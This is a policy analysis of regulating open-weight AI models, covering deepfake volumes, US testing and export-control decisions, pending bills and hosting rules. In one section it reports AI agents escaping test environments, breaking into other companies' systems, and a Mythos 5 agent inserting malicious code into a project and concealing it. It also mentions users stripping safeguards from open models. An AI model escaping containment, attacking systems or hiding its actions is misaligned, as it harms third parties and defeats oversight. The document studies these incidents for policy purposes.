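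Even the lower estimate is far above anything researchers have counted on a forum. By the higher estimate, Grok produced about 270,000 sexualised images a day, while the 4chan board had about 590 items a day a few weeks later. The comparison is imperfect because "sexualised" is a looser category than the forum study's, and one board is being compared with a whole service. It also leaves out pictures that people make at home and never post. But convenience must account for much of the difference, since Grok's users needed no graphics card or technical knowledge, and X gave them an audience.

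It was always clear which company was responsible. X restricted the feature on January 14, but the separate Grok app reportedly continued to undress people in images. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found explicit material still on the service.

Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States started investigations in January. The British regulator, Ofcom (2026), published an update on its investigation in October. In December, Vergnolle (2026) described the European Commission's investigation as a test of the EU's main law on online platforms in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, and asked whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce the ones it has.

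In Grok's case, enforcement looks more urgent than wider coverage. xAI was an identifiable company with customers and full control of its servers, so extending the law to hobbyists would not have changed what it did.

### Cyberattacks and biological weapons

Counting past incidents is less useful for these dangers than for images, because a single rare event could do more damage than thousands of small ones. Researchers therefore also ask how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. If a dangerous ability appears first in a closed model, its developer can watch for misuse and block it, but once an open model has the same ability, anyone with suitable hardware can use it unobserved.

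The gap in general ability between open models and the leading ones is now fairly small. Sharma reports that Kimi K3 is within one generation of the leading American models by independent measures. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and published the weights 11 days later.

Generations vary in length, and a model's general ranking is weak evidence of how dangerous it is in a specific area. An open model could write software nearly as well as the leading closed model and still be much worse at planning an attack on a company's network or helping someone handle a dangerous virus. To estimate those gaps, researchers would have to test open and closed models on the same tasks with their safeguards off. Any estimate would also soon be out of date. Lambert and Brand found that the best Chinese open model's score on one widely used index quadrupled in the 18 months to January 2026.

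Safeguards make the gap between closed and open models smaller in practice than it is in ability. A closed model may be more capable in virology but refuse to discuss viruses, while people can remove the refusals from an open one. 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, counted 3,471 uncensored language models on Hugging Face and 8,164 repackaged copies. An attacker would therefore compare an open model with the help a closed service would actually give a stranger.

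A model also isn't safe just because it trails the frontier. If a certain level of skill is enough to help an amateur cause a disaster, an open model that reaches that level is dangerous even if closed models passed it a year earlier. The lag matters mainly because it gives defenders time to find and fix weaknesses. Software companies can repair their programs in that time, but defences against a new disease take much longer to build, so the same lag helps less there.

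### How much harm would a rule for companies prevent?

A simple calculation shows how the parts of the problem fit together. Suppose a rule covers commercial services but not people who run models themselves. Let c be the share of harmful use that goes through the covered services, e the fraction of that use the rule stops, and d the fraction of the stopped use that moves elsewhere. Harm then falls by

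c × e × (1 − d).

If companies' services produce 800 of 1,000 abusive images (c = 0.8), and the rule stops 90% of those (e = 0.9), it stops 720 images. But people make half of the 720 at home instead (d = 0.5), so the total falls by only 360, or 36%. Without displacement, it would fall by 72%.

These inputs are illustrative. The nearest measurements come from the image studies, and none of them supplies a reliable value.

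| Input | Illustrative value | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| c, the share going through covered services | 0.8 | Open models made about 64% of the attributed items on one 4chan board, but it is unclear who ran them |
| e, the fraction the rule stops | 0.9 | No before-and-after count; reports of explicit material on Grok five months after X's restriction |
| d, the fraction that moves elsewhere | 0.5 | Signs of movement after Civitai's 2025 ban, but no measured fraction |

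The 4chan figures give a rough range for c on that board. If people ran all the open models at home, companies' services produced at most 36% of the items, and the rule would cut harm by about 16% with the other inputs unchanged. If paid services ran half of the open models, c would be 0.68 and harm would fall by about 31%. Among the general public c is probably higher, since most people who used Grok in January would not have known how to install an image model.

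That lack of skill also limits displacement. *It Takes a Forum* examined a thread in which software detected responses to only 62 of 17,702 requests for pictures. The true number is probably higher, but a person who loses a commercial app can't count on strangers to make the pictures instead.

However, some people do learn the skills. Of 172 named users who posted pictures in the thread, 71 had begun by chatting or asking questions, and 40 of those had interacted with someone who gave technical advice before they posted their first picture. Displacement may therefore be low just after a rule takes effect and grow as people learn and the tools get easier to use.

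The study also found that mentions of models and other tools rose briefly in July and August 2025, after Civitai's ban in May. It describes this as "possible displacement", but a rise in mentions can't show what fraction of Civitai's users moved.

The formula assumes that a picture does the same harm wherever someone makes it. This may overstate the harm from displaced pictures, because Grok posted its pictures directly to a social network, while someone who makes one at home still has to find an audience. If each displaced picture did half as much harm, harm in the example would fall by 54% instead of 36%.

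The value of e also depends on what the rule requires. A ban on sexual deepfakes might stop most of them on a service that obeys it. A duty to put a hidden mark in each picture or to publish a summary of the training data would stop very few, so e would be close to zero. This calculation leaves out the other benefits of such duties, such as helping investigators.

In the same example, people make 560 images outside companies' services after displacement, the original 200 plus the 360 that moved. If lawmakers extended the rule to private use but could stop only 10% of it, there would be 56 fewer images, and the total reduction would rise from 36% to about 42%. If they could stop half, it would rise to 64%. The value of extending the rule therefore depends heavily on whether anyone can enforce it against people at home.

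## Should developers who publish weights face the same duties as those who sell access?

Rules are hard to enforce against people running models at home, but the company that first publishes a powerful model is usually easy to find. In 2026 the US government had to decide whether to test such a company's models the same way as models that stay on their developers' servers.

### How open models dropped out of the US testing plan

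President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Under the order, the head of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of AI models' cyber abilities to decide which are "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with the government.

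All of this is voluntary, and the order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval for publishing a model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the cyber provisions as expanding voluntary oversight without imposing formal licensing. The order does not distinguish between open and closed models.

Officials added that distinction in the framework they wrote to carry out the order. They previewed the framework to companies on August 4 but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. It also includes a statement that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models*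 (2026) cites two sources for the exemption, and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three. Some of these sources may be the same people, since all three outlets were reporting on the same day's meetings.

One possible reason for the exemption is that, as Dahlkamp and colleagues note, open models did not yet match the best American closed ones. Another is lobbying. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, a chip company and major developer of open-weight models, had met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before. Nvidia staff also took part in the meetings on the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The timing is suggestive but doesn't show what persuaded the officials.

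The exemption soon looked temporary. Mitchell's sources said on August 5 that officials were considering adding open models, and a week later WIRED reported that they almost certainly would. According to a Chinese summary of that report, 凤凰网科技's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), a White House official expected the change within months. It would apply to open models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos-class models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

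These reports describe a plan but don't establish that officials carried it out. The White House had still not published the framework on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders couldn't check the text for the change. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the August preview had also left out most open-source developers. A developer who wasn't invited couldn't easily tell whether the government would want to see its next model.

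The wider argument continued on December 2, when the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, according to *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026).

### The case for equal duties

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks the exemption was a mistake. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026), he argues that the ordinary use of a powerful model creates foreseeable risks, which its developer should reduce to an acceptable level. Publishing the weights is a separate business decision that doesn't remove those risks.

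Meta provides the best example. An outside testing company set up a security test wrongly, which let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 get onto the internet and alter another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of its next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the exemption as sources described it in August, the government would have been willing to test 1.1 but not 1.2, although the two models were presumably similar.

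Other incidents that summer also involved AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves. Two OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Mitchell cites Hugging Face's count of 17,600 hacking actions in five days. MacCarthy describes a report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, about an agent using Anthropic's closed Mythos 5. The agent tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and then hide what it had done. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment but didn't break into anyone else's systems.

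These four incidents show that a model acting as an agent can cause trouble before its developer has released anything. That is a reason to require careful testing from every developer of such models, whatever it plans to do with the weights. Someone who wants to keep the exemption can also point to these incidents, because the three that affected outsiders all involved closed models, and MacCarthy accepts that some of the most disturbing examples did. But four incidents can't show which kind of model misbehaves more often, particularly when the number depends on who runs tests and who reports the results.

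Another argument for testing open models, which MacCarthy doesn't make, is that a developer can't correct a flaw in copies people have already downloaded. A company that sells access can add a filter or withdraw the model after launch. If it would take the company a month to notice and fix a dangerous flaw, a test that finds the flaw before launch prevents a month of exposure. If the company had published the weights, the same test would prevent exposure for as long as anyone kept using the copies. On this argument, testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones, and the framework had the priority backwards.

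### Is it pointless to test a model that people can change?

A common objection is that users can remove an open model's safeguards, sometimes within minutes, so the model a criminal uses won't be the one the government tested. MacCarthy describes how the research director of CivAI, a non-profit, asked a Chinese open-weight model without guardrails how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. This shows that the model no longer refused such requests, but not that its answer would have worked.

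MacCarthy replies that closed models can lose their safeguards too, through fine-tuning or distillation, and that this is no reason to leave the safeguards out. The comparison is a little weak, because a company that lets customers fine-tune a closed model can inspect their training data and close their accounts. Distillation also creates a separate model and leaves the original's safeguards in place.

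It would be better to test the open model with its safeguards removed. The executive order calls for a test of what a model can do, and testers can measure that whether or not the public version would refuse. They would also want to know how well a closed model's filters and monitoring work, but they should assume that some users of an open model will have neither. Under the same standard of acceptable risk, an open model might then fail a review that an equally capable closed model would pass.

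The test would still miss abilities that people add later. Testers could try some likely modifications, such as cheap fine-tuning on hacking exercises, but they can't anticipate everything that thousands of hobbyists and companies will do with a model over several years.

### What opponents fear losing

Open models let businesses adapt a model without asking its developer, and they put pressure on the prices of closed services. The Business Software Alliance says companies across many industries benefit, partly through lower costs. Open models also let people keep sensitive information on their own machines and let researchers examine the weights directly.

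MacCarthy agrees with much of this and calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea". He writes that Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association had campaigned against a different threat, the export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models that some officials had suggested in retaliation for the alleged distillation of American ones. Arguments about the value of open models are strong against a ban but weaker against a test, because a model that passes reaches the same users a few weeks later.

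A test does burden developers, though. According to Axios, a company would have to limit its employees' access to the model during the 30 days, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed records of who used it. A month is a long time in a business where Kimi K3 went from announcement to free download in 11 days. A large company might fit the review in while it prepares a launch, but a small one might have nothing else to sell in the meantime.

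Opponents also worry about China. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", and "China doesn't care about that." Chinese developers, who already lead in downloads, could release their models sooner and more cheaply if American developers alone went through the tests.

MacCarthy would make safety compliance a condition of access to the US market for every developer, foreign or domestic. He thinks this would also give the United States more leverage in its safety talks with China, and that exempting open models gives up that leverage. Such a condition might well persuade a company that hopes to sell hosting to American businesses to comply. But it would mean abandoning the voluntary scheme, and a laboratory that seeks no business from American customers could ignore it.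 MacCarthy's plan therefore also depends on barring noncompliant models from American hosting sites and cloud services.

### Duties a publisher cannot perform

Equal duties needn't mean identical ones, because some of them depend on controlling the servers.

| Duty | Company that sells access | Company that publishes weights |
|---|---|---|
| Test for dangerous abilities before release | Can do it | Can do it, and should include tests without safeguards |
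| Publish a safety plan and test results | Can do it | Can do it |
| Protect the weights from theft | For as long as it uses the model | Until it publishes them |
| Report serious incidents | Can look for them in its own records | Depends largely on other people's reports |
| Monitor users and block some of them | Can do it | Only on its own service |
| Correct or withdraw the model | Can do it for everyone | Can change only its own downloads and service |

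A law that required every developer to monitor all use of its model would implicitly ban open release. That could be defensible for an extremely dangerous model, but a legislature should decide on such a ban openly. A publisher can meet the duties in the first two rows and still release its weights, so it should be held to them.

Incident reporting is less clear-cut. A publisher can't search conversations it never sees, but it can set up an address for reports and pass on what it learns. If the law required both publishers and companies that sell access to report the incidents they know about, a company that sells access would probably report more because it sees more. A regulator shouldn't treat the publisher's shorter list as evidence that its model is safer.

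One benefit of publishing weights is that independent researchers can keep testing them for years and may find problems that a month of official testing missed, though for the gravest dangers those discoveries come too late.

### The free-speech objection

Publishing weights may count as speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. In the Bernstein case, the closest precedent, judges called the licence requirement for encryption code a prior restraint, but their court later withdrew the opinion. A law that made developers get the government's permission before publishing weights would look quite similar to that requirement.

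The government could reply that programmers read source code to learn from one another, but nobody reads billions of numbers that way. People mainly download weights to run them. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted what the program did. A publisher could answer that researchers study weights to understand how models work, so the weights also convey information.

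A company that sells access would probably have a weaker objection, because the government would be regulating a service the company runs for customers. Courts might therefore uphold the same approval requirement for closed models and strike it down for open ones.

Testing and disclosure duties are legally safer than a power to forbid publication, since the developer can still publish. Disclosure duties raise a smaller problem, because the government would be compelling the developer to make statements. American courts more readily accept this when the statements are plain facts about a commercial product. A university group that gives its model away might be able to argue that it has no commercial product. Even if a disclosure rule applied regardless of commercial activity, its validity could therefore still depend on whether a court considered the model a commercial product.

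### When would an exemption change what developers release?

If the government tests only closed models, some developers may publish weights to avoid the test. Others may keep their models closed, because passing a government test can attract customers. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) says the difference in testing had started to matter to banks, payment firms and merchants. WIRED reported that some officials feared companies would hesitate to use open models without the same official approval, and that American firms would then have less reason to develop them.

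A simple calculation shows which effect is stronger. Let C be what a developer expects to earn by selling access and O what it expects to earn by publishing the weights and selling related services. The review costs K, and government approval brings in extra business worth A. If the government reviews only closed models, the advantage of staying closed is

(C − O) + (A − K).

If the government reviews both kinds, A and K apply either way and cancel out, which leaves C − O.

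Suppose C is $50 million, O is $47 million and K is $5 million. These invented figures show how the choice can change.

| Review | Value of approval | Earnings if closed | Earnings if open | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | $50 million | $47 million | Closed |
| Closed models only | Nothing | $45 million | $47 million | Open |
| Both | Nothing | $45 million | $42 million | Closed |
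| Closed models only | $8 million | $53 million | $47 million | Closed |
| Both | $8 million | $53 million | $50 million | Closed |

The exemption encourages open release only when approval is worth less than it costs. In the fourth row, it discourages open release by doubling the advantage of staying closed from $3 million to $6 million. In that case, Nvidia and other supporters of open models might be better off asking for a review than for an exemption.

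Equal treatment is neutral here only because both kinds of release have the same costs and benefit, and only if the developer can afford the review. A non-profit that expects only $2 million from publishing a model can't sensibly spend $5 million on testing it, and might release nothing. This is the best argument for exempting small developers, but it applies equally to those with closed models.

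If the review were compulsory, the penalty would matter too. New York's maximum fine for a first violation of its AI law is $1 million. A developer that skipped a $5 million review and paid a fine of that size would save $4 million, before counting later fines and damage to its reputation. Under the EU's maximum fine, which is at least €15 million, skipping the review would cost more than doing it.

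The definition of "open" can also affect how developers license their models. The EU's partial exemption, for instance, requires a licence without commercial restrictions. If charging large companies brings a developer $1 million but the extra paperwork required without the exemption costs $2 million, the developer will do better to drop the charge. That makes the model more open without changing how safe it is.

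### Options between exemption and identical duties

The change that officials described in August would have subjected open models to testing only above a certain level of capability. It would have exempted the great majority of open models, including nearly everything hobbyists make. Unlike a threshold based on computation, it would also have treated a cheap, efficient model the same as an expensive one if both could do the same damage.

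If the government tests only models that match the current leaders, an open model that stays six months behind them never qualifies, even after it overtakes closed models that the government once thought worth testing. A fixed capability level would avoid this, but it would cover more models each year. Because the benchmark is classified, developers can't easily predict the result and outsiders can't check it.

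Developers could also release a model in stages. The executive order already describes the government seeing a model first and trusted partners seeing it next. An open-weight developer could add a period of selling access on its own servers, look for signs of misuse and then decide whether to publish the weights. Server access is safer at this point than giving partners the weights, which can leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA model did.

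A trial period on the developer's servers wouldn't reveal everything, because the model still has its safeguards and users who know the developer can see their requests may behave better than they would when running the model themselves. The delay would also help the developer's own sales, so a company might call it a safety measure while mainly wanting a few months without competition from its own free model.

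Developers could also leave dangerous material out of the training data. Unlike monitoring, this protection carries over to every copy. Someone who removes the model's refusals still has a model trained on little about the subject. They could try to train it on the missing material, but they would have to find it first. This approach seems most promising for narrow subjects, such as methods for making particular viruses more dangerous. It would work less well for cyberattacks, because attackers and defenders study the same flaws, and a model trained without that information is less useful to both.

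Instead of ordering any of this, a legislature could offer a safe harbour, which protects a developer from some lawsuits if it takes specified precautions. The publisher would then have a reason to test its model and record the results, and it would know in advance what the law expects. If the precautions are too easy, developers get legal protection for doing very little. A laboratory that American courts can't reach doesn't need the protection, so it has no reason to accept the offer.

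### What the bills in Congress would require

In June 2026, U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of a broad AI law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) calls the draft's rules for frontier models the most important part for many developers. A separate bill on frontier models, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), followed in July.

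The July text treats open and closed models much more equally than the White House framework did. Under the July text, a developer deploys a model by making it available to others "in interstate or foreign commerce" for use, modification or copying. The definition does not require payment, and the reference to commerce is Congress's standard way of invoking its constitutional power over trade. A free download that anyone in the country can use would very probably count as deployment.

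The bill also covers companies that sell access to a model and later publish its weights. It lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification" if the release makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Meta would therefore have to consider whether publishing the weights of a model already on sale would create new dangers. The Commerce Department would write the detailed criteria within 180 days.

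Like California's law, the bill covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It places heavier duties on large frontier developers, defined as those that had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. A laboratory that earned $20 million and spent $500 million in each of those years would qualify, with totals of $60 million and $1.5 billion, but it would fall below California's higher revenue threshold. A laboratory with no revenue would not face the heavier duties under either law.

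Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that they do. The plan would have to cover how the developer decides whether to release a model. The security requirement applies only to "nonpublic" weights, so a developer wouldn't have to protect weights it has already published. The largest developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need an assessment by an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department.

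The definition of catastrophic risk is likely to matter a great deal for open models. It excludes risk from information that people can already find in similar form, unless the other source is itself a foundation model. A developer could therefore cite a textbook to show that information was already available, but not a rival's open model. This would stop a series of developers from each excusing a release by pointing to the previous one. Another part of the definition makes its application to open models less clear, because it covers help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available", and help from a downloadable model is arguably publicly available.

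The bill would let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but not lower them. That makes sense if the main risk is that cheaper computing will bring harmless models under the law. But if smaller open models become dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different bill in September. Semafor called their unpublished draft the only viable option before 2027 and reported that AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on it. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relies on Reuters reporting, developers would have a duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision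 in court.

A power to block releases would be most useful for open models, because the government can order a company to switch off a closed model later. The free-speech objection is also strongest for open models. In Freedman v. Maryland, a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court promptly and prove its case. Under the Senate plan, the company would apparently have to sue. The senators might need different procedures for published weights even if the safety standard were the same.

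The draft bill would apply to the most advanced models, and Reuters named only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as American companies that have them. It might therefore not cover most open-weight developers at first, even without an exemption. It would also override state AI laws, so if it covered only closed models, it could remove the duties that California's law places on the largest open-weight developers.

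## What can still be regulated after weights are published?

After a developer publishes a model's weights, lawmakers can no longer rely on the developer to control how people use them, but they can still regulate others. Most people download the weights from a hosting site. The largest models need hardware that few people own, and most of the harm from pictures made at home comes after somebody posts them. Lawmakers can regulate the hosting, the hardware or the posting whether or not the person who released the model was selling anything.

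### California's rule for hosting platforms

From January 1, 2027, California will make download sites partly responsible for the models they offer. The rule is in AB 853, a 2025 law that amended the state's AI Transparency Act. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, explains that the rule covers any website or app from which Californians can download a generative AI system's source code or weights, whether or not anyone pays. That includes both Hugging Face and a hobbyist's free download site.

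Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025), these sites must not knowingly offer a system that doesn't add the disclosures the Act requires, chiefly hidden marks in pictures, video and audio. The disclosure duties don't apply to text, as the National Law Review notes, so hosts can presumably keep offering language models. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty. Each day counts as a new violation for AI providers, large social platforms and camera makers, but that clause in the 2025 text doesn't list hosts. If a court counted violations by model, a site that knowingly offered 1,000 image models that don't add the marks might owe $5 million once, rather than $5 million a day.

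The word "knowingly" greatly limits the duty. Legislators added it to an earlier draft and dropped that draft's ban on tools whose main purpose is to remove hidden marks. A site with two million models can't test them all, so it would have been harsh to hold it responsible for every unmarked one. But under the final wording, a host is safer if it doesn't check its models. Someone who wants an unmarked model removed will probably have to tell the host about it first.

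It's also unclear what counts as an unmarked model, since the software around a model usually adds the marks. If a host can satisfy the law by offering watermarking code next to the weights, as Black Forest Labs does with some models, users can leave the code out. If the weights themselves have to produce the mark, hosts might have to withdraw most of today's image models. A LoRA can't generate a picture without its base model, so it may not be a "system".

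A host could also argue that the Act's marking duty doesn't cover a hobbyist's fine-tune, because the duty originally applied only to providers with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000 weakens this argument if its final text removed that threshold.

On a strict reading, much of the burden would fall on lawful hobbyists. The maker of the Dutch painting model would have to add marking software or lose the model's page. A foreign host might block visitors from California rather than comply. There is no evidence yet of how hosts will respond, because the duty hasn't taken effect.

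### Why deleted models come back

Hosts already delete models under their own rules, but copies often reappear. Thousands did on Hugging Face after Civitai's ban. Nobody knows what share of deleted models reappears.

In one 4chan archive, 63% of the models had disappeared from their original site. This doesn't show how often deletion makes a model unavailable, because researchers could sample only models that somebody still had. If hosts deleted 1,000 models and 100 survived in an archive, a study of the archive would find only those 100.

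Deleting a model can also make it harder to find without destroying it. The re-uploads on Hugging Face have uninformative names, which might deter a casual searcher but not a regular user of the relevant forum.

Hosts could block exact copies with fairly little effort. A program can reduce a file to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and a host can refuse any upload whose hash is on a shared list of deleted models, though this works only on hosts that use the list. Changing a single number in the weights also produces a completely different hash. The fine-tune by wikeeyang comes in nine files, so blocking it would take nine entries on the list, and anyone who quantised it in a tenth way could upload the result. Tests of whether one model was derived from another might recognise altered copies, but they would also flag a lot of legitimate uploads.

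### Could a ban work through hosts and cloud companies?

MacCarthy goes much further and thinks safety reviews need to be backed by a ban on dangerous models that fail them. He thinks the government could enforce the ban against open models too, through the same intermediaries, because users would have to download the weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and US law applies to all of these companies.

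The usual objection to a ban, which MacCarthy quotes from the AI reporter Tony Peng, is that published weights "are shared globally in minutes". A ban would then stop American companies and researchers but not criminals abroad, who would still download the model.

The strength of this objection depends partly on the model's size. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, points out that some open-weight models need specialised hardware while others run on a personal device. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes. Holding it would take 21 of the 24-gigabyte graphics cards that hobbyists use to make LoRAs, so most people would have to rent hardware. A cloud ban would hardly affect the 4B version of FLUX.2 klein, which runs on a gaming computer.

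MacCarthy's argument also depends on cloud companies knowing more about their customers than they do. A company that sells access to a particular model can withdraw it within hours. A company that rents out machines sees only that a customer has uploaded a large file and is using a lot of computing power. To find a banned model, it would have to inspect customers' files, which would end much of the privacy that hospitals and law firms pay for. It could instead check the identity of anyone who rents a lot of hardware, though that would probably help more in investigating an attack than in preventing one.

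A ban would work best on ordinary businesses. A bank is unlikely to run its customer service on an illegal model when its auditors can ask where the model came from. This fits MacCarthy's case for testing open models, which is largely about the risks of ordinary use. The accidents of summer 2026, in which agents escaped from tests or altered other firms' systems, involved companies that employ lawyers and have reputations to protect. A ban enforced through hosts and cloud providers could prevent some accidents like these even if every criminal kept a copy of the model, but it would mostly just inconvenience a deliberate attacker.

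MacCarthy also compares a ban on dangerous models to gun bans and to laws against copyright infringement and child abuse images, which governments keep even though some people break them. Guns seem the weakest comparison, because somebody has to make or smuggle each illegal gun, while one surviving copy of a model can supply everyone. Copyright is a closer comparison, because software piracy persists but large firms mostly pay for their licences.

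He accepts that US law can't easily reach hosts, companies and customers abroad, and hopes China will cooperate with the United States, as it already does against child abuse networks and scam centres. This would be a harder request because most of the capable open-weight models are, as Hedlin notes, Chinese, so China would be helping to suppress its own companies' products.

The same fact means that a ban would burden lawful users. If a popular Chinese model failed the test, every American firm that had built on it would have to start again with another model. *Where the Weight Lies* (Meyers, 2026) asks what a ban would mean for digital sovereignty, roughly a country's control over the technology it depends on. A ministry or city government outside the United States that kept its model on an American site could lose access to it because of a US government decision.

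The free-speech objection to licensing could also apply to an order to delete published weights. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing scheme for weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech.

### Export controls before and after publication

Export controls can stop a closed model quickly. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person, even one inside the United States, access to its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

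According to Lawfare, a site about national security law, officials cited a possible "jailbreak", a way around the models' cyber safeguards. It was the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than chips. The Biden administration had drawn up controls on closed weights, but the Trump administration dropped them in 2025 before companies had to comply.

It isn't clear that the law allows such an order. Commerce sent its demand in a secret letter to one company. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, it is also unsettled whether a provider exports anything when someone abroad prompts a model and gets a reply.

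The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the reversal showed how hard the restriction was to sustain while comparable models were available elsewhere. That may be part of the explanation, but the government also got the safeguards in return. While the order was in force, American customers also lost access to both models, though they were not its target.

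If officials had found the same weakness in a model with public weights, the developer couldn't have switched off the copies or added safeguards to them, so the government would have had much less to gain by bargaining with the developer.

The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence, advertising it as a model that any business could download and run on its own hardware. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Lawfare calls the Z.ai release "the market's reply", but training a model takes longer than a day, so the order probably gave Z.ai a good sales pitch for a model it was about to release anyway. Figures showing that Anthropic's customers had moved to GLM-5.2 would be much better evidence of displacement.

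US export rules generally don't control technology that is already public, and the Biden administration's controls on AI models also left out published weights. A company could therefore have avoided the controls by publishing its model's weights for anyone to download, even though the controls were meant to keep models from foreign rivals.

Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are an obvious candidate, since they are physical objects with sellers, and a foreign laboratory needs thousands of them to train a leading model or serve it to millions of people. But chip controls act slowly and don't affect a finished model that runs on a gaming computer. A government could also control weights before their developer publishes them, or the access that American companies sell abroad, but both rules apply to identifiable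 companies and don't affect copies already published.

### Payment firms and app stores

A payment company can pressure a website without a court order, wherever the site is. Such pressure, along with new laws, probably contributed to Civitai's May 2025 ban on models of real people.

The ban removed a large and easily searched collection of deepfake models. Thousands of the models survived on Hugging Face, but Civitai's users didn't necessarily follow them there. Civitai's visitors could search for celebrity models by tag, whereas people who asked for a picture on 4chan usually got no answer. The ban probably reduced casual use and had much less effect on people who knew how to make a model themselves. Nobody has counted the pictures people made before and after the ban, which would settle the question.

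Pressure from payment processors works only on someone who needs the money. Civitai had a business to protect, but the people who made its AI models of celebrities earned almost nothing from tips, and few of them would stop if they lost that income. A volunteer archive with no customers would be just as hard to pressure.

The ban also affected lawful users. It applied to real people in general, so it presumably covered performers who had agreed to a model of themselves, as well as satire about politicians. A payment company can act quickly against a site that ignores complaints, but it is poorly suited to deciding what people may publish. It doesn't have to hear from these users or justify itself to a judge, and it may care more about its own reputation than about their rights.

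Apple and Google have similar power over phone apps. Removing a "nudify" app from their stores takes it away from people who wouldn't know how to install an image model, who are probably most of its users. The app's maker can still move to a website, and hobbyists can run programs on home computers without going through an app store. The stores could also have removed the Grok app when it reportedly kept undressing people in images after X had restricted the feature, but everyone who used Grok for something else would have lost the app too.

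### Laws against making the images and keeping the tools

Criminal law can apply to anyone who uses a model, wherever the model came from. Since February 6, 2026, it has been a crime in England and Wales to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish such images. Both laws apply regardless of payment or how much computation went into the model, and neither restricts people who make lawful images.

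The police still have to find the culprit. Someone who makes an image at home and shows it to nobody has broken the English law but left very little evidence. Most cases will probably begin when a victim sees the image.

Britain's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* also makes it an offence to make or adapt a tool for creating child sexual abuse images, or to possess, supply or offer such a tool. This covers programs, electronic files and services, and the maximum sentence is five years in prison. The offence doesn't depend on commercial activity, so it applies to a person who posts a model fine-tuned for this purpose for free, or merely keeps it on a home computer.

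According to the Home Office's factsheet, AI-generated abuse images were already illegal in Britain before the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, but the models that offenders had fine-tuned to make them were not. Some offenders sell these models to others at a large profit. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online, discovered an anonymous web page with links to models of 128 named victims.

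The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on April 29, 2026, but under its commencement section the government has to set a start date for the image-generator offence by regulations. DWF, a law firm, describes a first group of provisions that the government brought into force that summer. In late July, the official text still marked the image-generator offence as not in force. Until it starts, prosecutors have to rely on the older offences of making, possessing and sharing the images themselves.

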